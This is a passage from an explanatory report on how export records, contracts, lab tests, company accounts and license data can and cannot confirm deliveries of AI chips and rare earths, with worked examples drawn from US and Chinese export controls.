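Officials faced the same difficulty during the Cold War and dealt with it by involving the importing government. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as COCOM. They worried that a machine licensed for a buyer in Western Europe would continue east. From the early 1950s they used a procedure with two certificates:

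1. The importer asks its own government for an import certificate. In return it undertakes to bring the goods into the country and not to re-export them without permission.
2. The importer sends the certificate to the foreign seller, who submits it with the export license application.
3. After the goods arrive, the importer shows its government evidence of entry, and the government issues a delivery verification certificate.
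4. The seller passes this second certificate to the agency that granted the license. If it never comes, the agency knows which shipment to ask about.

The procedure adds confirmation from the importing country's government, which has its own customs records and no financial stake in the sale. It also makes the importer liable in its own country for a false undertaking, which matters when the exporting country cannot prosecute it. But the second certificate normally confirms only that the goods entered the country. It does not show that they reached the end user, and they could be re-exported soon afterwards.

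The Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM, which ended in 1994, relies on members to exchange information about certain exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, which contains the US rules on special reports, requires exporters to report some sensitive goods for this purpose twice a year. Each entry needs only the classification, the number of units and the country of destination, and the importing government does not confirm any of this information.

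BIS dropped its general requirement for import certificates and delivery verification certificates in 2015, but Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department, Singapore Customs and Taiwan's International Trade Administration still have procedures for issuing both. The United States has its own versions, forms BIS-645P and BIS-647P, for American importers whose foreign suppliers need them.

These certificates would now help only a little with AI chips. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a certificate showing that accelerators had arrived there might be proof of a violation. A certificate from Singapore would confirm that servers had arrived there, but the American concern is mostly about where they go next.

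The old procedure fits rare earths better, because the American complaint is that too little arrives. US customs could certify on BIS-647P that two tons of yttrium oxide had entered the country, and both governments would then have the same count. Neither government's account of the Busan truce provides for such certification. It also wouldn't do much for the Chinese suppliers who fear that customers will resell to banned users, since it doesn't track goods after they enter the country.

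China issues a related document, the end-user certificate, for goods coming from the United States. American companies must quote its number when they report shipments of certain powerful computers to China. The certificate concerns the intended user and is issued before the shipment, so it is closer to the import certificate than to delivery verification.

### What exporters must report to the US government

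The most thorough American shipment report covers computers above a set performance level that go to listed destinations, including China. By the end of the month after the export, the exporter must give BIS the license number, the end user's address, the carrier, the waybill number and the serial numbers. eCFR's *High performance computers* shows that this requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026. BIS could use these details to do much of the reconciliation above, but they all come from the exporter, which certifies them only to the best of its knowledge.

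BIS also receives quarterly reports from chip factories, which list the product names and number of advanced chips sold to each chip designer with "authorized" status. Factories can leave out designers that BIS has separately approved, including Nvidia. BIS can therefore use the reports to check on less familiar designers, but not to count the accelerators that appear most often in smuggling cases.

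The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, introduced a new reporting condition. It exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from its license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if someone reports the transactions. The subsidiary in the example qualifies, but a Malaysian-owned cloud company would need a license.

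The reports are monthly. Each is due by the first business day of the following month, according to the National Law Review, and must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the detailed export classification
- the product name and stock-keeping number
- the computing performance
- the quantity and the transaction date

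Lawyers' summaries differ on who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning whichever company ships the goods or hands them over. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions only the exporter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to the American recipients in its opening summary but to the exporter in its main text.

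Morrison Foerster's version is the most plausible, because the license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and the condition for avoiding it should apply to the same transactions. If reexporters must report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will learn about servers flown from Taiwan to an American company's data center in Malaysia, for which there is no US export filing. It might not learn about them if only companies exporting from the United States must report. BIS has posted instructions for the reports and warns that they may change.

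Under the monthly schedule, the first reports were due on December 1, 2026. In the example, BIS would learn about 30 servers on February 1 and the other 20 on March 1. It would not learn about the three swapped machines, because the reports don't have to include serial numbers. They also don't have to include a waybill number or confirmation of receipt. The older report on powerful computers includes serial and waybill numbers, so the newer one, though written with smuggling in mind, is easier to file but harder to check. The newer report also covers only recipients with American parent companies, presumably the recipients BIS worries about least.

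The rule also lets shipments already on their way on November 19 finish under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days, by December 19, A&O Shearman reports. A waybill from November 18 may therefore show that a consignment needs no license, which gives a seller who missed the cutoff by a day a reason to backdate the waybill.

Another part of the rule deals with remote use, which shipping papers do not record at all. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" now needs a license, wherever the data center is. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo and from Macau. The measure is, roughly, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations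 per second, so the threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

The limit equals about 95 eight-chip servers. The 50 servers in the example total about 6.3 million units and are below the limit on their own, but the rule counts linked data centers together. A small data center could also need a license under an older control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS reads that control as covering any data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

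Exporters have to get information on how the data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. If the data center later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs permission then, even though no chip has moved.

The same rule abolished the program for trusted foreign data centers, and with it the operators' inventory logs and twice-yearly reports. BIS's general program for trusted foreign buyers continues. Under the data-center program's broadest status, a company could not put more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside an approved list, according to the terms on CustomsMobile. To check location limits such as this, BIS needed to know what was installed in each place on a given date.

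The monthly reports record movements instead. In principle one can work out an inventory from movements:

chips on site = chips there at the start + arrivals − departures

BIS now has a legal right to reports of many chip arrivals. Reports of departures are less reliable, because a company that diverts chips will not report sending them away. The inventory calculated from the reports will then be too high until someone counts the machines. How much information BIS has lost depends on how many data centers had joined the old program, but the new reports do not replace that program's inventories.

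### False papers, confidential files and resale

Smugglers falsify these records. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The participants had misdescribed the goods in shipping papers and hidden their destination. Reconciling records from separate sources has a fair chance of exposing this kind of fraud, because a smuggler can easily write "computer parts" on an export filing but will find it harder to make the airline's weights, the manufacturer's serial numbers and a foreign customs declaration match it.

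Checking shipment records is much less likely to expose a lie that concerns only the end user. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the equipment, which had gone on to Malaysia. In such a case the waybills, declarations and serial numbers can all be accurate, because the false statement is about the future and can't be disproved from transport documents.

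Outsiders can seldom try to reconcile these records. US law keeps individual export filings confidential and similarly protects what companies tell BIS about licensed trade. Commercial data firms sell information from the manifests of ships that arrive in the United States, but air cargo records are not public in the same way, and AI servers often travel by air. The secrecy has a decent justification, since the filings would reveal prices and customers to competitors. But it means that a journalist or a foreign government usually has to rely on an official's account of what the records contain. Even the two governments involved in a shipment each hold only half of the record unless they agree to share.

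Resale is even harder to detect from shipment records. Suppose the subsidiary in Malaysia sells five of its servers to a local broker. The new rule covers transfers within the country, so the seller would need a license first. A dishonest seller could skip the license and deliver the servers by van, with no waybill or customs declaration. The documents from the original shipment would still match one another.

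The importing country can notice more easily. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, and it now plans a disclosure scheme for chip imports and power use. Malaysia has some incentive to follow through. BIS will consider how effective each of the five countries' export controls are when it reviews license applications for them, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

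The two disclosures would be more useful together. Subtracting permitted re-exports from imports gives the number of chips that should be in the country, and electricity use gives a separate indication of how many are running. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. If Malaysia had imported 2,000 of these servers and permitted no re-exports, they could draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the data centers that bought them used only 8 megawatts more than before, some servers might be idle or awaiting installation, but officials would have a reason to ask where the rest were.

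Power use can show only large gaps, though. The five servers in the van would draw 50 kilowatts, well within the daily variation of a large data center. Disclosures for each data center could direct an inspector to a particular building, but a national total would combine the power use of AI servers with that of every other kind of computer. And if the chips entered Malaysia under a false description, the import figure would be too low, so power use might look normal even after some of them had left.

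## How companies confirm that suppliers have delivered

A company that buys chips or rare earths can open every crate and test the contents, which customs officers and outside auditors can rarely do. It also has good reason to check, since it doesn't want to pay for missing goods. Its receiving and test records are usually the best evidence of delivery, but few become public. Under a sales contract, "delivery" may also take place thousands of miles from the buyer.

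### When a contract counts goods as delivered

A sales contract deals separately with title, which is ownership, and risk, which determines who bears the loss if goods vanish. Exporters usually set when risk passes by using a standard term from the International Chamber of Commerce's Incoterms rules.

If the 50 servers bound from California to a cloud company in Malaysia are sold "free carrier," risk can pass to the buyer when the seller hands the crates to the buyer's carrier in California. If they are sold "delivered at place," risk passes when the crates are ready for unloading at the data center. If two servers disappear on the way, the seller has delivered all 50 under the first term and the buyer bears the loss, but under the second the seller has delivered only 48. Incoterms do not cover title, and some sellers keep it until the buyer pays, so a company may be running servers it does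 not yet own.

The buyer normally has a right to inspect the goods. A United Nations convention applies to sales between American and Chinese companies unless the contract excludes it. It requires the buyer to examine goods as soon as practicable and to report defects within a reasonable time, two years at most. A buyer that doesn't report defects in time can lose its remedies. Complaint letters are therefore useful dated evidence, and a supplier that never received one has a decent argument that the goods arrived as agreed.

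Receiving staff count the servers, look for damage and scan the serial numbers. Technicians then switch on each machine and check that its software detects eight AI chips of the right model. They run heavy calculations for a day or more to reveal overheating and faulty memory. Finally, they test the servers together, because one slow connection can delay a job that runs on hundreds of chips. The buyer may withhold part of the price until it has signed an acceptance certificate.

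Many contracts also treat goods as accepted if the buyer does not object within a set number of days. A data center still waiting for power could accept all 50 servers this way without switching any of them on. An auditor should therefore ask for the test logs as well as the certificate.

### Weighing and analyzing rare earths

A rare-earth buyer has to find out how much of the right compound is in the drums. Suppose a coating company buys 2,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide. The powder absorbs moisture and carbon dioxide from the air, so a laboratory heats a sample and measures how much weight it loses. If the sample loses 1.5 percent, the company has received 1,970 kilograms of oxide, even though the shipment weighs 2,000.

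Suppliers often quote purity as yttrium's share of the rare earths in the powder, so a figure of 99.999 percent does not account for moisture, iron or silicon. A company that coats chipmaking equipment needs separate limits for those, and its laboratory can measure traces of them with mass spectrometry.

The sample also has to represent the whole lot, so an inspector draws powder from several drums, mixes it and divides it into sealed portions. The buyer and seller each test one and keep another in reserve. If their results differ by more than the contract allows, an independent "umpire" laboratory tests a reserve portion, and the contract sets out how its result determines the price.

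### When the goods do not arrive

If a supplier fails to deliver, the buyer can usually buy elsewhere and claim the extra cost. A company that contracted for 500 kilograms of yttrium oxide at $100 a kilogram, but has to pay another seller $250 a kilogram, has a basic claim of $75,000. Its loss from an idle production line may be much larger, but contracts often cap or exclude such losses, so the size of a settlement is a poor guide to how severe the shortage was.

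Payment records can also be misleading evidence of delivery. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes the goods. If the minimum is 100 tons and the buyer takes 60, the payment record overstates deliveries by 40 tons.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing, and being refused an export license can qualify. Under the UN convention, the seller must also show that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the obstacle into account when it signed. China introduced its controls on yttrium in 2025, so a Chinese supplier that promised yttrium in 2024 has a much better case than one that promised it in 2026. A careful seller would now make the contract conditional on getting a license.

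A force majeure notice helps an investigator because it is dated and gives a reason. The reason may be false, since a supplier tied to an old, low price gains by escaping the contract when prices rise. To check the reason, the buyer can ask to see the license application and the refusal. Some Chinese suppliers stopped US shipments in 2026 because they feared punishment. That fear would probably be harder to defend as force majeure than a written refusal.

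### What Nvidia's accounts count

Outsiders can't normally see these records, so they often turn to company accounts. In its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) gave three large figures that readers could mistake for measures of chips delivered.

| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity commitments | $279 billion | Parts and factory capacity that Nvidia has arranged to buy |
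| Inventory | $31.6 billion | Materials and products that Nvidia still holds, at cost |
| Revenue for the quarter | $96.2 billion | Sales that Nvidia has recognized, at the selling price |

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are the furthest from a delivery. They are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and cover products that Nvidia has yet to make. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them before it places firm orders. Tom's Hardware reported that of the $390 billion total in late October, only $69 billion was due by the end of the fiscal year in January 2027.

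Inventory is closer, but most of it was not ready to ship in July. FXStreet (2026) divided the total into $11.3 billion of raw materials, $13.4 billion of unfinished products and $6.9 billion of finished ones. These amounts are not directly comparable with revenue because inventory is recorded at cost. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent, so goods that cost it $1 sell for about $4. If the finished products earned the average margin, they would bring in about $27 billion, or nearly four weeks of sales at that quarter's rate.

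Commitments and inventory do not always lead to deliveries. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations when the US government began to require licenses for the H20, a chip the company had designed for China (Game Industry Library, 2025).

Revenue is the best of the three measures because a company recognizes it when control of the product passes to a customer. But that customer is often not the end user, so revenue can include a chip that is still on an assembly line in Taiwan, waiting for other server parts. Revenue also includes networking equipment and software, so dividing it by the price of a chip would overstate the number of chips.

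Even a chip that has reached its end user takes time to install. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, including nearly $20 billion from Vera Rubin, its newest system. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia told investors its largest cloud customers had brought these systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. If shipments were even through the quarter and every customer needed a month, about a third of the systems shipped that quarter were not yet running when it ended. The true share was probably higher, because shipments were likely rising in the product's first quarter.

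Nvidia's deals with some AI cloud companies make its revenue even harder to interpret. These companies buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from them. These commitments totaled $36 billion as of July, and they shrink as other customers use the capacity. Nvidia therefore records a sale before anyone knows how much outside demand there will be for the machines.

Payment dates do not reliably show when chips were delivered either. Some customers paid Nvidia in advance, a total of $15.6 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, while others now pay later. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts the average time to collect payment at 60 days, up from 45 a quarter earlier, and attributes the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements.

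### Sold goods that stay with the seller

A seller can sometimes record a sale before the goods leave its warehouse. In a bill-and-hold sale, the customer buys the goods but asks the seller to keep them, perhaps because the customer's data center isn't finished. US accounting rules allow the seller to recognize revenue if the arrangement has a genuine reason and the goods are ready to ship. The seller must also identify the goods as the customer's and be unable to use them or send them to anyone else.

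An auditor can check these conditions by asking for the customer's written request and finding the labeled crates. If the conditions are met, the sale is legitimate even though the customer has not yet received the chips.

Companies have also recorded sales too early. In 2020 Super Micro paid $17.5 million to settle accounting charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying them. The commission found that the company had recognized revenue on goods it had sent to warehouses but not yet delivered to customers, shipped some goods before customers authorized it, and shipped others incorrectly assembled. Companies are most tempted to record sales early at the end of a quarter, so an investigator should look hardest at sales from the quarter's last few days.

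### OpenAI's shares in AMD

Some chip deals attach a reward to each stage of delivery. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in accelerators, gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each if it meets a series of conditions. At $600 a share, the highest price target in the deal, they would be worth $96 billion. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to investors, sets out the stages:

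1. The first block of shares vests, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to it, after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. This is the only gigawatt that OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy.
2. Further blocks vest as purchases grow, up to a total of six gigawatts. AMD blacked out the steps in between.
3. AMD's share price must also reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the last block.
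4. More technical and commercial conditions, also blacked out, apply before OpenAI can exercise its right to any of the vested shares. The warrant expires on October 5, 2030.

AMD's notice to investors ties the first block to "delivery" of the first gigawatt, but its press release ties it to "deployment." Chips in a warehouse would count as delivered but not deployed. The notice is probably the better guide because it summarizes the legal terms, although the full vesting schedule is secret. The last block requires OpenAI to *purchase* six gigawatts, which can happen well before delivery.

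A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips it covers depends on what else uses that power. Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment at a planned site in Ohio to include about 1.5 million of its GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. If a contract instead counted the whole building's power, and cooling and other overheads added a quarter to the equipment's demand, a gigawatt would cover about 280,000. The number per gigawatt will be different for AMD's chips, and the public documents do not define how gigawatts are counted.

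Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and outside companies can also count toward the total, so the chips need not be in OpenAI's own data centers. If AMD announces that the first block has vested, that will be good evidence that it has delivered a gigawatt, because AMD would be giving away valuable shares. If the block does not vest, AMD may still have delivered the chips but missed its share-price target.

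Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at the Ohio site, up to $105 billion. Its obligations take effect in phases as each data center is ready for service. Readiness for service is better evidence of a working building, but not of how many chips are running in it.

### Chips as collateral

Lenders have their own reason to check that chips exist, because they may have to seize and sell them. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. Lenders often release the money for such loans in stages as the borrower acquires equipment.

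Before each payment, a lender can ask for the supplier's invoice, proof of payment and a list of serial numbers, and can have the data center's owner confirm that the machines are on site. It may send an engineer to compare the list with the machines in the racks, or ask to see the serial numbers that software reads from the running chips. It also searches public registers of secured loans to check whether the borrower has pledged the same equipment to someone else.

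Registration does not prove that the equipment exists, since nobody at the registry visits the data center. In the United States, a lender that finances an equipment purchase can generally take priority over earlier lenders if it registers its claim within 20 days of the borrower receiving the equipment, so lawyers on both sides want a precise record of the delivery date.

False collateral can go unnoticed for a long time in the metals trade. In March 2023 the London Metal Exchange invalidated ownership documents for 54 tons of nickel in a Rotterdam warehouse after some of the bags were found to contain stones. Traders had found the documents acceptable. The exchange then had warehouses check their other bagged nickel, at least by weighing it. A lender that accepts drums of rare-earth oxide as collateral would also need a laboratory test, because a dishonest borrower could fill them with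 the same weight of a cheaper powder.

A lender's checks are weaker evidence against diversion, because the lender wants the chips to exist and the borrower to repay. A prohibited customer who rents the chips may pay the borrower on time. The lender still has some reason to care about diversion, since a government could seize the equipment or fine the borrower.

### Counting volumes under a rare-earth contract

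MP Materials, which mines rare earths at Mountain Pass in California, announced an agreement with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The department guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium products for ten years. It also agreed to ensure that defense and commercial customers would buy all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years after the factory is built.

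The price guarantee covers products that MP stockpiles as well as those it sells. Suppose that in one quarter the market price is $80 a kilogram, and MP sells 500 tons of qualifying products and stockpiles another 200. The government owes $30 a kilogram on all 700 tons, or $21 million, including $6 million for material that no customer has received. Someone who estimated deliveries from the government's payment would overstate them by 40 percent.

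The promise about magnets, like the Serra Verde contract, covers the whole output rather than a fixed tonnage. Production records and sales invoices could confirm that the department had kept the promise, but not that defense manufacturers had enough magnets.

Any rare-earth contract also has to state which form of the material it counts. A ton of neodymium oxide contains about 0.86 tons of metal, and the rest is oxygen. Typical neodymium magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earth by weight, so 0.86 tons of metal is enough for nearly three tons of magnets, before factory losses. For the same material, a mine could therefore report one ton, a metal refiner 0.86 tons and a magnet maker almost three tons, and adding these figures would count the material three times.

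### Orders, stocks and surveys

Only buyers know how much they needed and didn't get. Their unfilled orders overstate that amount during shortages, when buyers place duplicate orders. A company that needs ten tons of yttrium oxide may order ten from each of three suppliers and plan to cancel two of the orders when one arrives. The suppliers then have 30 tons of unfilled orders for a real shortage of ten.

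Stock levels are harder to inflate by accident. A company can work out what it received from its own books:

deliveries = material used + closing stock − opening stock

If a company started a quarter with 600 kilograms of a rare-earth input, used 500 and ended with 400, it received 300. At that rate of use, the remaining 400 kilograms would last about 73 days. An investigator could compare the 300 kilograms with supplier invoices, which is not possible with an answer such as "supplies are tight."

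In September 2021, during the chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies for information, including stock figures, and received more than 150 responses. In January 2022 it reported that chip users' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The companies reported these figures themselves, though a number of days is easier to check than an opinion. Many respondents also stood to gain from government support for chip factories, which the department was then urging Congress to fund.

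Surveys by business associations often ask for opinions, and companies with a problem are more likely to reply. If 40 of an association's 400 members respond and 30 of them report shortages, a headline could state that 75 percent of respondents lack supplies, but the survey has found shortages at only 7.5 percent of members. The same caution applies to the survey of US companies that NDTV Profit cited in July 2026. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many respondents use the metals in short supply.

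Respondents may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies, to get American negotiators to take a tougher line, or to excuse their own late deliveries. Others may play it down to avoid alarming investors or offending the Chinese officials who decide on their licenses. There is no good reason to assume that these biases cancel out.

Companies' actions can be more informative than their survey answers. A company is unlikely to send executives to Beijing over a minor delay, so Applied Materials' visit in 2026 is fairly strong evidence of a real problem, but it doesn't show how many tonnes were missing. To measure the shortfall, an association could ask each member how many kilograms of each material it had ordered, received and used in the past quarter, and publish only the totals.

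## What export licenses show about deliveries

An export license sets the most that its holder may ship, and the holder may ship less or nothing. News reports nevertheless often treat license figures as a measure of trade. These figures become public because officials quote them and legislatures sometimes release them, whereas buyers' records of what they received seldom become public.

The fill rate is the share of that permission the holder uses:

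fill rate = quantity shipped ÷ quantity licensed

In the earlier example of a cloud company, the license allowed 1,200 accelerators and the seller shipped 960, so the fill rate was 80 percent. But the customer had ordered only 1,000, so shipments were 4 percent short of the order, not 20 percent. The fill rate also does not show that the customer had received only 800.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains that BIS licenses generally last four years, that applicants supply good-faith estimates of quantity, and that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of licenses. Exporters have good reason to estimate high, since unused permission does them little harm and a second application could take months. Even a company that ships its full licensed quantity at a steady pace over four years will have shipped only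 12.5 percent of it after six months.

In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of 113 licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, China's top chipmaker. The Commerce Department replied that approvals were not shipments and that exporters used only around half of all licenses, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a repost of a Reuters report. BIS added that the approvals alone gave no meaningful insight into exports to the two companies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The department had a political reason to play down the totals, but it was right that they don't show how much was delivered.

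Its "half" is the share of licenses used, not the fill rate. If an exporter has one license for 100 chips and another for 900, and ships all of the 100 and none of the 900, it has used half of its licenses, but its fill rate is 10 percent.

### China's licenses for rare earths

China's controls of April 2025 treat the listed rare earths as dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Under regulations in force since December 2024, an exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) with its sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents that identify the end user and the end use. The foreign customer must supply much of this information and promise not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without the ministry's permission. These documents can reveal a company's customers and product plans, so some buyers may prefer not to take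 part in an application.

The regulations provide for two main kinds of license. A single license covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general license can name several end users and last up to three years, but only exporters with a working compliance system can get one. The general licenses China began to issue after the Busan truce reportedly run for one year and specify a volume for each customer, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026), a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert.

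Single licenses are better evidence of shipments than general licenses. Each used single license corresponds to one consignment, so an official could count the used licenses to find out how many consignments had left. A general license for 12 tons might lead to twelve shipments or none. Tracking shipments under a general license requires adding up the customs declarations made under it, and China does not publish those totals by license.

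General licenses have mostly gone to buyers with a record of past purchases. Evenett writes that they help large producers and their regular clients but do not change the process for smaller producers. A new American magnet factory with no purchase history would presumably still need a permit for each shipment. This may partly explain why market participants in Bloomberg's *US Rare Earth Buyers Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (2025) reported that China was delivering more finished magnets but that American companies still could not get the materials to make their own.

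### Why approval rates do not give tons

The best-known figures on Chinese licensing come from the European Union. Its trade commissioner said that China had approved 50 percent of applications in October 2025. By December, EU officials put the rate at about 75 percent, Evenett reports. This increase does not mean that deliveries to European manufacturers also rose by half.

An approval rate counts applications, which can be for any amount. In this invented case the rate rises from 50 to 75 percent while the approved tonnage falls by 40 percent:

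| | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 40 | 40 |
| Applications approved | 20 | 30 |
| Average quantity approved | 5 tons | 2 tons |
| Total approved | 100 tons | 60 tons |

The approval rate for export licenses can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by number or by value. From 2018 to 2023, BIS decided 3,934 applications that involved blacklisted companies in China and approved 2,641 of them, or 67 percent. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion and the rest $545 billion, so the approval rate by value was 38 percent.

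General licenses distort the approval rate further. Suppose ten of the 30 approvals in December were for repeat shipments to one carmaker, and a single general license then replaces all ten. That leaves 31 applications and 21 approvals, so the rate drops from 75 to 68 percent even though the same material can be shipped.

The approval rate also depends on whether pending applications are counted. The trade commissioner said that officials had more paperwork than they could process. If exporters have filed 100 applications and officials have approved 30, refused ten and not reached the other 60, the approval rate is 75 percent of decisions but 30 percent of applications. The published figures do not make clear which method the EU used.

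Even a total in tons would give only the denominator of a fill rate, the share of licensed tonnage that is shipped. Evenett warns that China may license more than its exporters ship, in which case the trade figures make its policy look stricter than it is. A customer might buy less than its license allows because its own sales are weak or because its supplier is afraid to ship. The European rate is also a poor guide for US buyers, who fared much worse than European buyers in Evenett's compilation of customs volumes.

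### Keeping rare earths from military users

China still bans exports of dual-use goods to US military users. Under the suspended rules of October 2025, officials would also have refused most licenses for military users in other countries.

MOFCOM does its main check before it grants a license, when officials read the end-user documents and can compare the quantity with the stated purpose. If a company applies for ten tons of magnets for washing-machine motors but its output needs only six, officials have reason to ask about the other four. The company may just be building up stocks, as many have tried to do since the 2025 shortage, when some manufacturers held only about a week's supply of magnets.

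The regulations also let the ministry verify the end use after export. It can put a customer that does not cooperate on a watch list, and exporters then cannot use general licenses to supply that customer. A customer that breaks its promise can lose all access to Chinese dual-use goods. But Chinese officials have no general right to enter an American factory, so in practice they depend on what the customer and its supplier send them.

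The largest gap in these checks is that Chinese material used in civilian products can free up other material for military use. A magnet maker that supplies both carmakers and missile makers could put all its Chinese dysprosium into the car magnets and use dysprosium from elsewhere in the missile magnets. Its end-user statement would be true, since no Chinese material would have reached a military user. Yet without the Chinese supply, the company might have had too little dysprosium for the missiles. An end-user check can't prevent this unless China refuses to supply any company with military customers, which would also cut off much civilian manufacturing.

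The end-user papers would be excellent evidence of who had asked for what, which would help anyone measuring deliveries to American industry. But MOFCOM keeps them confidential, and the foreign buyers probably prefer that.

### The US rule on H200s for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny applications to send chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800. AMD's comparable MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900.

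The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from anywhere else, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Most of these chips come from factories in Asia, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China, and that extra stop leaves records that a direct flight from Taiwan would not.

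The rule caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to customers for use in the United States, but its text describes the cap in two ways. The introduction applies the percentage to units, while the binding text applies it to total processing performance and counts US shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The two methods give the same limit for identical chips. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it can send 500,000 to China. The limits would differ if BIS let a company count a slower version for China as the same product. If that version were half as fast, the performance cap would allow a million chips and the unit cap 500,000.

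Outsiders cannot check whether a company has stayed within the cap, because applicants give their US shipment figures to BIS, not to the public. The cap limits exports, not licenses, so a large approval does not prove that a company has exceeded it.

Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale beyond its fee must test a sample of chips that it chooses from each batch. The tests take place in the United States and check that the chips' speed, memory and connections are within the specifications in the license application. The exporter must file the laboratory's certificate with BIS before the goods leave.

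The buyer checks create more records. The applicant must describe the Chinese customer's physical security and how that customer screens its own customers. It must also list any remote users that are located in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are headquartered there, and certify that the chips are not for military use. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate.

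The 25 percent tariff is a separate measure, which Trump imposed by proclamation on January 14, 2026, on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes it as a 25 percent cut of revenue required by the BIS rule, but the rule contains no such condition. A share of revenue would track sales to China. The tariff is due when chips enter the United States, even if they never leave again, so tariff payments don't by themselves show that chips were sold to China.

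Only some of these steps create a record that anyone could count:

| Step | Record | What it can count |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Chips requested, and chips already shipped to US customers | The ceiling, and the basis for the cap |
| Entry into the United States | Import declaration and duty payment | Chips brought in, including any that stay |
| Laboratory test | Certificate filed with BIS | Batches cleared for export |
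| Departure | Electronic export filing | Chips that the exporter declares |
| Buyer checks | Security description, screening procedures, list of remote users | No quantities |

If customs officials published the duty paid on these chips alone, a reader could estimate the number of chips. For example, $100 million in duty at 25 percent would mean $400 million of declared value, or 20,000 chips at $20,000 each. The export filings would be better evidence of shipment. But the rule does not require the Chinese customer to confirm receipt, so none of these records shows how many chips were delivered.

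### Approvals and shipments of H200s

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell AI chips to China. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000 of them, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a post on a political website, puts the approved total at 879,868 chips in 21 applications as of May 11.

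These records are much more useful than China's approval rates because they give quantities by buyer. The US government had approved 26 percent of the chips requested, but the share varied widely by buyer. Business Today reports that Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it sought, while Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of about 950,000.

The applications are weaker evidence about where the chips would go. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from RedState, a conservative outlet that reviewed the files, quotes the committee as finding that the risk of diversion was rated low in every application. But New York Times reporters found empty offices at the listed addresses of two companies that Nvidia's applications named as installers. The empty offices don't prove smuggling, but they show that a license file can contain an applicant's assurance about a company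 that someone visiting its address would have doubted.

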